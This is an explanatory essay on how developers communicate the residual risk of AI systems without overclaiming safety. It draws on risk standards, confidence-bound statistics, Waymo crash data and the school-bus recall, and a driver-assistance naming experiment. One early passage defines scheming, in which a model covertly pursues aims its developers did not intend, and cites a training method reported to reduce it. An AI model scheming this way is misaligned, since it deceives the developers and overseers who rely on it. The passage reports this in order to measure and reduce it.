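# Communicating the Residual Risk of Deployed AI Without Overclaiming Safety

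## Residual risk, safety claims and the forms overclaiming takes

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all measures to reduce it are in place. Every AI system in use carries some. A driverless car will eventually hit something, software that reads mammograms will miss some cancers, and a chatbot will sometimes give a desperate person bad advice. Developers have to describe this risk to customers, regulators and the public, and most of the terms they use come from safety engineering, which developed around reactors, aircraft and medical devices.

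ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the international standard known as ISO 14971, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same wording, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows. Because severity counts as well as probability, a captioning tool that garbles one word in fifty can carry less risk than a dosing tool that errs once in a million prescriptions. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, breaks the probability into people's exposure to the hazard, the chance that something then goes wrong, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. So the same software can carry a different level of risk on a ward where a nurse checks its output than in a bedroom at night.

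According to the guide, some residual risk always remains because every product contains hazards. The guide ranks the ways of reducing risk. A design that removes the hazard comes first, then guards and protective devices, and last information for the user, since people may not follow it. Information still counts as a risk reduction measure, so if a developer's estimate of residual risk assumes that users follow the manual, an advertisement that leads them to ignore it makes the estimate wrong.

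*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the example of a training method, presented by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Scheming is when a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Any scheming the method fails to catch may become residual risk that the developer accepts. The percentage measures only how often scheming occurs, so the harm it would do has to be estimated separately.

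ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for deciding whether residual risk is acceptable, but it specifies no acceptable levels. The EU AI Act doesn't set a level either. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers of high-risk systems must reduce both the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* says these duties begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* criticised the test early on, calling the Commission's original draft unworkable and arguing for adding reasonableness and cost–benefit considerations. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* links "acceptable residual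 risk" to the British safety principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the owner of a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of the next reduction would grossly exceed its benefit.

### Two meanings of "safe"

ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. A lift that very rarely kills someone can still be safe in this sense.

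The same guide warns, however, that the public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. It advises drafters to drop the word wherever it adds nothing, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". The first edition, published by ISO/IEC in 1990, contained much the same warning. The clause cites no survey, but an engineer and a passenger can easily agree on every figure about a car and still disagree about whether it was honest to call the car safe.

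Engineers also attach conditions to safety claims. In automated driving, the operational design domain describes the specific conditions in which a system should behave properly. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, show why such conditions matter with a hypothetical example of software that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator. Its developers train it on patients at King's College Hospital in London, and a hospital in Tokyo then installs it. In the worst case, it systematically misjudges the Tokyo patients even though its code is unchanged. General-purpose models have the same problem on a far larger scale. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that without a defined operating envelope, these models have so many applications that their risk is intractable to evaluate. The claim "This chatbot is safe" omits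 the conditions that the engineering sense of "safe" depends on.

### From evidence to reaction

A safety claim is any statement, name, figure or image from a developer that leads an audience to believe something about how safe a system is. Both a published crash rate and the badge on the back of a car qualify. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for published assertions that concern highly capable general-purpose models and are liable to inform governance, standards or procurement. That definition suits a scientific conference, but it would exclude most of the safety claims that car buyers and patients see.

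Driver assistance software steers and brakes while a human must watch the road and stay responsible. The developer makes a claim based on some evidence, perhaps a year of test drives on motorways. The buyer forms an expectation from that claim, and the expectation shapes how she uses the system, including how often she looks up from her phone and whether she tries it in town. If she trusts it in situations where its real performance does not justify trust, that is overreliance. When an incident occurs, the injured, the courts, regulators and the press react by comparing what happened with what the developer said beforehand. This sequence of evidence, claim, expectation, use, incident and reaction can go wrong at any step. For example, a buyer can form the wrong expectation even when the claim is careful, or a reckless claim can stand for years because no incident exposes it.

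Overclaiming means leading an audience to believe, by statement, implication or omission, that a system is safer than the developer's evidence supports. A claim is calibrated when its strength and scope match that evidence. Whether a claim is calibrated depends on the evidence available when it was made, not on whether the system later causes harm.

Under what Vishwarupe and colleagues call "right-scaling", researchers who cannot show their evidence even to confidential reviewers may still mention a result, but may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. In their assessment, ordinary image recognition results currently come with code and a fixed test set, while a developer's conclusion that a model poses little systemic risk comes with almost no traceable method.

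### Six forms of overclaiming

The examples here are invented.

- Absolute safety: a manufacturer advertises a delivery robot that "cannot hurt anyone".
- More certainty than the data allow: a robotaxi company with three months of driving and no deaths announces that its cars are proven to prevent fatal crashes.
- Extension beyond the tested conditions: a firm tries its sepsis alarm on adults in one hospital and sells it to children's wards as clinically validated.
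- A false impression from a name or image: a carmaker sells driver assistance as "Chauffeur", with a film of a man reading a novel at the wheel.
- Omission of a known hazard: the maker of a skin-cancer app publishes its overall accuracy and leaves out its own finding that the app misses more melanomas on dark skin.
- A promised safety process that the developer does not follow: a laboratory pledges that outsiders will test every model before release, then ships an update that no outsider has seen.

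Real cases mix these forms of overclaiming. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence for the 737 MAX-8. The system differed in key ways in the new aircraft, so the argument extended beyond tested conditions. There was also an omission, because pilots did not learn of the differences, and fatal accidents followed.

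The distinction is worth keeping because the remedies differ. The robotaxi company could repair its announcement by giving the range of death rates that its few miles leave open. No added figure repairs a name like "Chauffeur", and the skin-cancer app's published accuracy may be correct to the last decimal. With the laboratory's pledge the wording may have been sincere on the day, and only later conduct made it false. (Consumer-protection law applies its own tests for deception.)

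Omission is probably the form of overclaiming that outsiders find hardest to catch. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) defends model cards, the documents that describe a model's testing and limits, but concedes that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively in them. It also discusses "safetywashing", in which an organisation creates an appearance of safety by disclosing information or satisfying metrics that do little to make the system safer. A list of forty passed tests can mislead in this way even if every entry is true. The paper's suggested checks include third-party audits and independent community benchmarks, which help because they give developers less control over what is reported.

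### Overstated risk

A claim can also overstate risk. Suppose an existing screening method seriously harms 50 of every 100,000 patients and a new AI system harms 30. If an alarming warning keeps half of the patients on the old method, 40 are harmed (25 by the old method and 15 by the new system), ten more than if everyone had switched. The old method is the comparator, the alternative against which people judge the system's safety. A warning that omits the comparator can cause harm even when everything it says is accurate.

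Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject human performance as a yardstick, at least for military systems, arguing that AI's failures are distinctly and unpredictably different from people's. They have a point about averages, because a system that harms fewer people overall may harm different people, or harm them in ways that nobody is prepared to catch. But a patient choosing between a clinician and a program still needs the comparison, and ISO/IEC expressly allow evaluation by comparison with similar products. The sensible response is to give the comparison and describe the unfamiliar failures alongside it.

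### Safety claims as fallible knowledge

Kaas and Habli, of the University of York, argue that if certainty is out of reach, a developer who calls a system safe is asserting fallible knowledge. They mean claims that rest on a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

They start by separating facts from values. Whether a lift's cables should be a hundred or a thousand times stronger than the load requires is a value judgement. Once that requirement is set, whether the cables meet it is a matter of fact, and "this lift is safe enough" is a claim about that fact. The claim counts as knowledge if it is true and the speaker came to believe it through a reliable process, such as reading and understanding the test results. That knowledge is fallible because a safety case is an informal argument, which makes its conclusion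 likely without proving it, and because new facts can undermine it, such as untrained staff starting to use ventilator software.

No one can be certain that an AI system is safe. Its learned behaviour can differ from what its developers intended, and even someone who can inspect every connection in a neural network may not understand why it produced an output. One model may also underlie many products, so that a single flaw affects all of them.

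This is a convincing argument against any claim of absolute safety. It also answers the worry that developers who cannot be certain should not call anything safe, since people know many things they could turn out to be wrong about. And it implies that developers have a duty, which they easily forget, to re-examine a safety claim when the conditions behind it change.

The separation of fact from value is shakier. Kaas and Habli admit in a footnote that two people may disagree about whether the same evidence meets a threshold, and Vishwarupe and colleagues classify "safe enough" as a normative claim because it argues for a decision to deploy. Stating the threshold brings the two positions closer. "Wrong in fewer than one case in 200, the limit the hospital set" is a factual report, whereas a listener who accepts "safe enough" on its own is accepting a limit she has never seen. The account also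 doesn't include degrees of fallibility. Under it, a claim based on ten patients and a claim based on ten thousand are both fallible, but calibration is largely about the difference between them.

Kaas and Habli apply the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation to communicating such claims. The maxims are to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more, to assert only what you have adequate evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear. The maxim about evidence comes close to a ban on overclaiming. But Kaas and Habli assume that the safety claim is true and rate an exchange by how efficiently it persuades the listener, so their approach is little help when the claim is inflated. In one of their dialogues, a patient asks how the clinician can be sure of the ventilator software. The clinician mentions that such procedures always carry risks, then says, "I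 am confident it will correctly predict when you will be ready". Kaas and Habli judge this answer sufficient for a patient without technical training, but it gives no error rate, and a patient could easily come away expecting no errors. All the dialogues are imaginary, so they provide no evidence of what real patients would understand.

### The quarrel over borrowed vocabulary

Kaas and Habli write about safety cases done properly, but Heidy Khlaaf objects that AI companies use the term, and others like it, more loosely. In her 2023 paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, she argued that words implying compliance with established safety practice give "a false sense of safety" when the practice is missing. Her main example was alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue human goals and values. An aligned system does what its makers intend, but safety engineers consider what harm follows,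 including harm from the intention itself.

Two years later Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, named the pattern "safety revisionism" and extended the list. In cybersecurity, red-teaming means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds, but in AI it has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs. A safety case traditionally shows that a system meets a risk threshold set beforehand, ideally through public deliberation. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed such a ceiling for nuclear power at about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in routine living. Industrial engineers grade safety functions on a numerical scale. At the lowest level a function may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest it may fail no more than 0.01% of the time. Khlaaf and West contrast these standards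 with AI developers' claims that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", which include no number and no definition of catastrophe.

Other safety specialists agree with much of this. Feakins and colleagues, including Habli, find that safety cases for advanced AI mostly argue that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing bad. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that tests are one step among many. Their field calls a safety case written at the end to confirm a decision "paper safety". Kroll and colleagues add that accidents can happen even when every component works to specification, so a model's benchmark score cannot by itself establish that the deployed system is safe.

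The charge is strongest where anyone can check it, such as on whether a framework states a threshold. It is weaker as a dispute about who may use the word "safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define the field as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, which includes alignment work whenever it aims to reduce harm. Industrial-style numbers would not settle the matter either. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly on systems this unpredictable, and a failure rate quoted to two decimal places on poor evidence would itself be an overclaim. They still think the older discipline has techniques worth transferring, including a written record of each residual risk and of who accepted it.

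Khlaaf and West also write mainly about defence, and they treat dangerous model capabilities as speculative, a view that has aged badly. Vishwarupe and colleagues record that when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, independent evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and another outside body accompanied the company's own risk assessment. They also record that key sections of the risk report remained redacted and that outsiders still could not reproduce the safety findings, which is close to Khlaaf's earlier complaint. A buyer or official who hears the borrowed term "safety case" and thinks of aircraft certification will expect a threshold, a record of design decisions and an independent check. A company that has none of these has overclaimed, even if it defined the term carefully in its own documents.

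## How much safety the evidence can support: crash statistics and rare harms

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot in 10,000 conversations and finds no harmful replies. A short calculation gives the strongest safety claim this result can support, but saying that the chatbot never harms anyone would be an overclaim.

Assume that every conversation has the same unknown probability p of going wrong, and that no conversation affects another. The chance that n conversations in a row all go well is then (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the luckier the developer must have been to see a clean run. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

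(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. The result, 3/n, is the 95% upper confidence bound, the highest rate of harm still reasonably compatible with the data. The approximation is good once n passes about 30. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

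So 10,000 clean conversations are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. If the chatbot goes on to hold 100 million conversations, up to 30,000 could be harmful. This is an upper limit, so the true number may be far lower, even zero. The rule also gives the test size needed to support a claim. A developer who claims fewer than one failure in 100,000, as the company Pieces did for severe hallucinations in its medical software, needs about 300,000 outputs without a failure.

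### Deaths per mile

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. They compared the cars with a human rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives roughly 275 million miles without a death, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from their work. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Even then, the developer could claim only that the cars were probably no deadlier than human drivers.

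Kalra and Paddock concluded that demonstrating a self-driving car's reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, so test driving alone could not provide the evidence before release. Driverless taxis have since driven many of those miles in paid service. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026.

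The 275 million figure is easy to misuse because it assumes no deaths and depends on the death rate chosen for comparison. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The US death rate in 2024 was higher than the rate used for that figure, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles, and a comparison with it would require 250 million miles without a death.

### When the count is above zero

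Most systems in wide use have some failures on record. If failures occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k failures is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where m is the average number expected over the exposure, the amount of use in which failures are counted. If k failures are observed, the exact 95% interval for m runs from the value at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% chance to the value at which k or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. Dividing both ends by the exposure converts them to rates.

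| Failures observed | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

(With no failures the upper end is 3.7 instead of 3 because the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the top.)

The interval is wide for small counts. Three failures are compatible with a true average anywhere from under one to nearly nine, a fourteenfold range. With a hundred failures, the interval narrows to within about 20% of the count.

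A common shortcut for estimating the uncertainty in a failure count is to add and subtract about twice its square root, which treats the errors as a symmetrical bell curve. For three failures, this gives a range from −0.4 to 6.4, where the lower limit is impossible and the upper limit is too low. For zero failures, it gives a range from zero to zero, which amounts to a claim of perfect safety. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for relying on the bell curve at low crash numbers. RAND had estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to validate a 20% improvement on human drivers, Volvo 5 billion for 50%, and Mobileye 30 billion for 99.9%. The paper proposed upper limits suited to counts of zero to ten fatal crashes.

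### What breaks the inference

The formulas assume that the test resembles real use. If a developer generates 10,000 test conversations from 50 templates, and each template tends to succeed or fail as a whole, the effective n is closer to 50 and the upper bound is about 6%. Random sampling from real use fixes that problem, but the sample may include very few conversations with people in a small, high-risk group. If one conversation in a thousand involves a person in crisis, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten such conversations, and ten clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% among people in crisis. The overall bound of 3 in 10,000 is still correct, but it is nearly useless for judging the risk to them.

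Software updates also weaken the evidence. Strictly speaking, each release is a new system with no track record, so old results count only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one. The problem is worse if the developer finds a failure, patches it and reruns the same prompts, because a second run without failures mostly shows that the patch handles those prompts.

Missing reports can bias a comparison in either direction. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. For crashes that only damage property, Waymo's safety page gives the regulator's estimate as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. Driverless companies must report even minor contact, so comparing all their reported crashes with police records makes them look worse than they are. This assumes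 that the companies report honestly, but Cruise, a former Waymo rival, did not fully disclose what happened in a 2023 crash.

People can disagree about whether robotaxi safety is improving because total crashes can rise with miles driven even as the crash rate per mile falls. According to KFI AM 640's *Robotaxi Accidents Rise In L.A., Data Show Safer Driving* (2026), Waymo reported 219 crashes in Los Angeles in 2025 and another 186 by early October 2026. Song (2026), in *Waymo Robotaxi*, reports that the company points instead to a falling rate per million miles. The rate is what a passenger needs when choosing a ride, while a resident who wants to know how many crashes to expect nearby needs the count.

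Whether Waymo's service increases or reduces crashes overall depends on how many human-driven miles it displaces. At Waymo's current injury rate, it would take more than five robotaxi miles for each human-driven mile displaced to cancel the benefit. Waymo argues that its service would increase crashes overall only if it raised total driving by more than 80%, but that threshold is wrong because robotaxi trips that replace no human driving add crashes from the first mile. The company's optimism is probably justified, but this argument doesn't establish it.

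Crash comparisons can also mislead when they mix units. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo notes that US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. An analyst who compares a robotaxi fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the 1.9 crash rate will make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it should.

### Waymo's published comparison

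Waymo counts all the crashes it must report to NHTSA, regardless of fault. It compares them with a human benchmark built from police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. The benchmark excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, but does not adjust the rates for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles.

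Waymo calculates 95% intervals for its crash rates with the exact Poisson method and for the percentage differences with Clopper–Pearson, a related exact method. It shows these intervals as error bars. The intervals in this table are approximations based on Waymo's published rates and differences, calculated as if the human rate were known exactly.

| Crash type, 271.3 million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Waymo crashes implied | Approximate 95% interval |
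|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 3 | 85% to 99% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 183 | 79% to 85% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 80 | 77% to 85% fewer |

These differences are large, and chance does not explain them. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller fleet's crash count, so a larger human sample would hardly narrow the interval. Waymo correctly makes this point in reply to people who sometimes object that its mileage is tiny beside the trillions of miles Americans drive each year.

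However, the intervals account only for chance. They leave out any error in the correction for unreported crashes, for which Waymo says it cannot easily calculate an interval. Without that correction, the human injury rate would fall to about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%, so the conclusion would still hold.

The serious-injury figure is less certain because it rests on about three crashes. Waymo takes severity from police reports and marks a case as unknown when it cannot get the report in time. If three such cases turned out to be serious, the count would double. The rate would still be about 90% below the human rate, but "95% fewer" is too precise a claim to base on about three crashes.

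This evidence doesn't yet support a claim about deaths, and Waymo doesn't make one. It says it has driven too few miles to detect a difference, and it includes deaths in the serious-injury category. At the 2024 national rate, about three people would die over 271 million miles of human driving, though this is only a rough guide because the national rate includes freeways. A fleet that halved the risk would often record one or two deaths, but a fleet no safer than human drivers could easily record the same number by chance.

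Waymo cites simulations in place of crash data on deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is decent evidence about the deaths that human drivers cause now, but it can't include deaths that only a driverless car would cause, because the simulations reconstruct crashes that happened with human drivers.

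### Outside checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, ran its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, covering about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. For injury crashes alone, the institute found 81% fewer, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

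The two analyses agree less well city by city. The institute found crashes 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports the opposite order for injury crashes, with a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. This is partly because the institute's city figures include crashes without injuries. The human baseline also matters, because in Waymo's data its own injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix (0.67 and 0.56 per million miles), while the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco. A claim that Waymo is "90% safer" in San Francisco therefore largely reflects the high injury rate for human drivers there.

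All human drivers may not be the right comparator, since they include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has good figures for the miles that sober, attentive people drive. Its study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, did include a stricter comparison with recent-model vehicles. The study found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than for recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap. The result doesn't show how Waymo compares with better-than-average drivers.

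Professional drivers may be the most relevant comparison for a taxi service. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, quotes a report by Impact NYC which found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of crashes involving serious injury or death. Miller rejects the finding. Waymo has so few serious crashes on record that the result will be sensitive to how an analyst defines "serious". Neither conclusion deserves much weight until analysts apply the same definition to both fleets' crashes.

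Another objection is that robotaxis drive empty between passengers, with nobody inside to injure. Waymo answers that its count includes people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seats. Since airbag crashes fall by the same 82% as injury crashes, empty cars are unlikely to account for much of the difference.

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argued that the question remained open and that cities have better ways to prevent fatal crashes anyway. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that Waymo's rate of serious injuries per mile is about one-tenth that of human drivers. Zipper is right about deaths, but the evidence on injuries now strongly favours The Argument for Waymo on the city streets where it operates. Neither the data nor the rebuttal supports a claim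 about robotaxis in general, because Waymo's record is not evidence about other companies' cars. Zipper's point about other safety measures is a policy question, and Waymo responds that cities can pursue both.

### School buses

Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes is 82%, but the reduction varies by crash type, from 96% for collisions at intersections to 48% for rear-end collisions. These figures don't include hazards that haven't yet caused a crash, so the average can be excellent while a specific hazard goes unmeasured.

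American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as what prompted it.

According to the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, the software sometimes classified a car waiting at a stopped bus as being in the way, and the car moved off. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of 12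 traffic citations and no collisions.

Miles driven before August were poor evidence about software whose behavior changed that month. Waymo defends pooling miles across releases by arguing that dividing them would weaken the statistics. That is true, and recent miles make up most of the total, but a pooled figure shows little about any faults the latest update introduced.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that, in announcing the recall, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was proud of having "12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers". The statistic may well be accurate, but it doesn't measure safety around school buses. The absence of collisions is also weak evidence. Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026. Even if none of them caused a collision,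 that record alone would be consistent with a chance of up to about 12% that a car passing a bus hits someone. The real chance is surely much lower, but the reason to think so is that the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working, and 24 violations without a collision would add very little support.

Waymo also said it believed the fix had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. It declined to suspend service in school districts, although Austin's school district had asked it to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. In an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) had cited the 19 incidents the district had documented by then and asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at those times or planned to.

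School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes a district memo of 20 November listing five violations since Waymo's letter of 5 November. This early evidence that the fix had not worked was fairly weak, because Waymo was still installing the new software for most of that period. The district gave stronger evidence in January, when it told School Transportation News that violations had continued after both the update and the recall, most recently two days before.

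NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes that incident of 12 January. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Its software queried a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past. Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus, so Waymo's claim to do better than people is at least plausible. But here the software had stopped the car correctly, and the hazard recurred because of a person's mistake, which the repair described in the recall would not have prevented.

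The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded six cases since May, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. If any of the six happened before August, the recall report leaves out an earlier cause.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents. International Business Times' *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had completed the fix.

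A query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. "Most" is also a share of the incidents counted, not adjusted for exposure. The faulty release had been in broad use for only about two months before the fix was complete, so a longer period afterwards could contain more incidents even at a lower rate.

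Bot Mutiny quotes Waymo's reply that it has made "significant improvements" and has "received no citations since March". This evidence has a similar weakness, because citations depend on someone recording the violation and issuing a ticket, and the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Violations per stopped bus, before and after the fix, would be a much better measure, but NHTSA has marked even the total number of incidents as confidential.

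## Product names and disclaimers: how wording changes expectations and use

Car buyers are more likely to know the names of a car's features than its crash rate. A feature's name can itself be a safety claim, and it can mislead buyers even when the manual describes every limit correctly.

A system's name affects how drivers expect it to behave because they have to predict what it will do in situations the manual never mentions. They base these predictions on their understanding of how the system works, which researchers call a mental model. Suppose a manual explains that a driver assistance system cannot detect stationary cars, but doesn't mention fallen branches. A driver who sees a branch ahead has to guess whether the system will detect it, and her guess will probably depend on whether the system is called "Assistant" or "Chauffeur".

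Drivers also see the name every day, but they may read the manual only once. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) describes an earlier study in which 15 drivers learned about adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed automatically, and then used it on ten drives over two months. The drivers tended to forget the limitations they had learned about in training unless they encountered them on the road. This is a problem for a manufacturer that relies on its manual, because fewer drivers will have encountered the rarer failures.

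### One system under two names

Singer and Jenness, of the research firm Westat, ran an experiment on this for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a charity funded by American motoring clubs. They recruited 90 licensed drivers around Washington, DC, none of whom had used a system that controls both speed and lane position. All 90 learned about the same system, Cadillac's Super Cruise, in a car with its logos covered.

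The researchers called the system "AutonoDrive" for half the drivers and stressed its capabilities and how much work it saved. They called it "DriveAssist" for the other half and stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Each half had three groups of about 15 people. One group read a printed guide, one watched a video and one sat beside a researcher who demonstrated the system on a freeway.

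The DriveAssist and AutonoDrive materials contained the same important safety information and nothing false, but they differed in emphasis. The DriveAssist guide had a photo of a driver with her hands on her lap near the wheel, while in the AutonoDrive guide the driver was smiling with her hands behind her head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic until he reached the limitations, which he read quickly and in a flat voice. The researcher cautiously lowered his hands to his lap in the DriveAssist demonstration, but in the AutonoDrive one he raised them dramatically from the wheel and vouched for the system himself.

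After the training, participants filled in a questionnaire and drove about 31 miles on a Maryland freeway, with a researcher in the passenger seat. Partway through, the system handed control back with no advance notice, flashing a red light on the steering wheel. Participants then answered many of the same questions.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary of the study (2020) reports that the AutonoDrive group were significantly more likely to believe that the car would detect and respond to hazards such as a construction worker in the road, even though both groups had been explicitly told in training that it would not. They were also more willing to talk on a phone while using the system. On the road, they kept their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals for longer, and more of them took at least five seconds to respond when the system handed back control.

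Hands-off time is the weaker of these measures, because Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to check that they are looking ahead. The slow responses are more worrying, because at 60 miles an hour, the speed limit on that road, a car travels 440 feet (134 metres) in five seconds.

Nearly all participants in both groups knew they had to pay attention the whole time. Their mistake was about what the car could do. So a manufacturer could survey its customers, learn that almost all of them know they must supervise the car, and still have a large problem with overreliance.

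Singer and Jenness expected the gap between the groups to narrow once people had driven the car, but many of the differences persisted. Some participants became more confident that the system could handle situations beyond its abilities. Drivers probably give too much weight to an uneventful drive of about 35 minutes, which is very weak evidence of safety.

Longer experience with a system may correct false beliefs about it. In a simulator study that Singer and Jenness describe, 51 people read accurate or inaccurate descriptions of adaptive cruise control and then used it on three trips over six weeks. Their beliefs became more accurate, and those who had read an overstated description ended up trusting the system least. But false beliefs have had the least chance to be corrected in the first weeks with a new car.

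People who saw the live demonstration rated their training more useful than those trained by other methods did, but they also kept their hands and feet away from the controls the longest and were the least likely to respond promptly to the handover. Real buyers often get their demonstration from a salesperson. When researchers posed as customers at Boston-area dealers for six brands, many salespeople described safety-critical systems inadequately or wrongly.

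### What a name does by itself

Because Singer and Jenness randomly assigned people to the two versions, the difference in wording and presentation probably caused the difference in behaviour. But the photos, the tone of voice and the researcher's posture changed along with the name, so the experiment can't isolate the name's effect.

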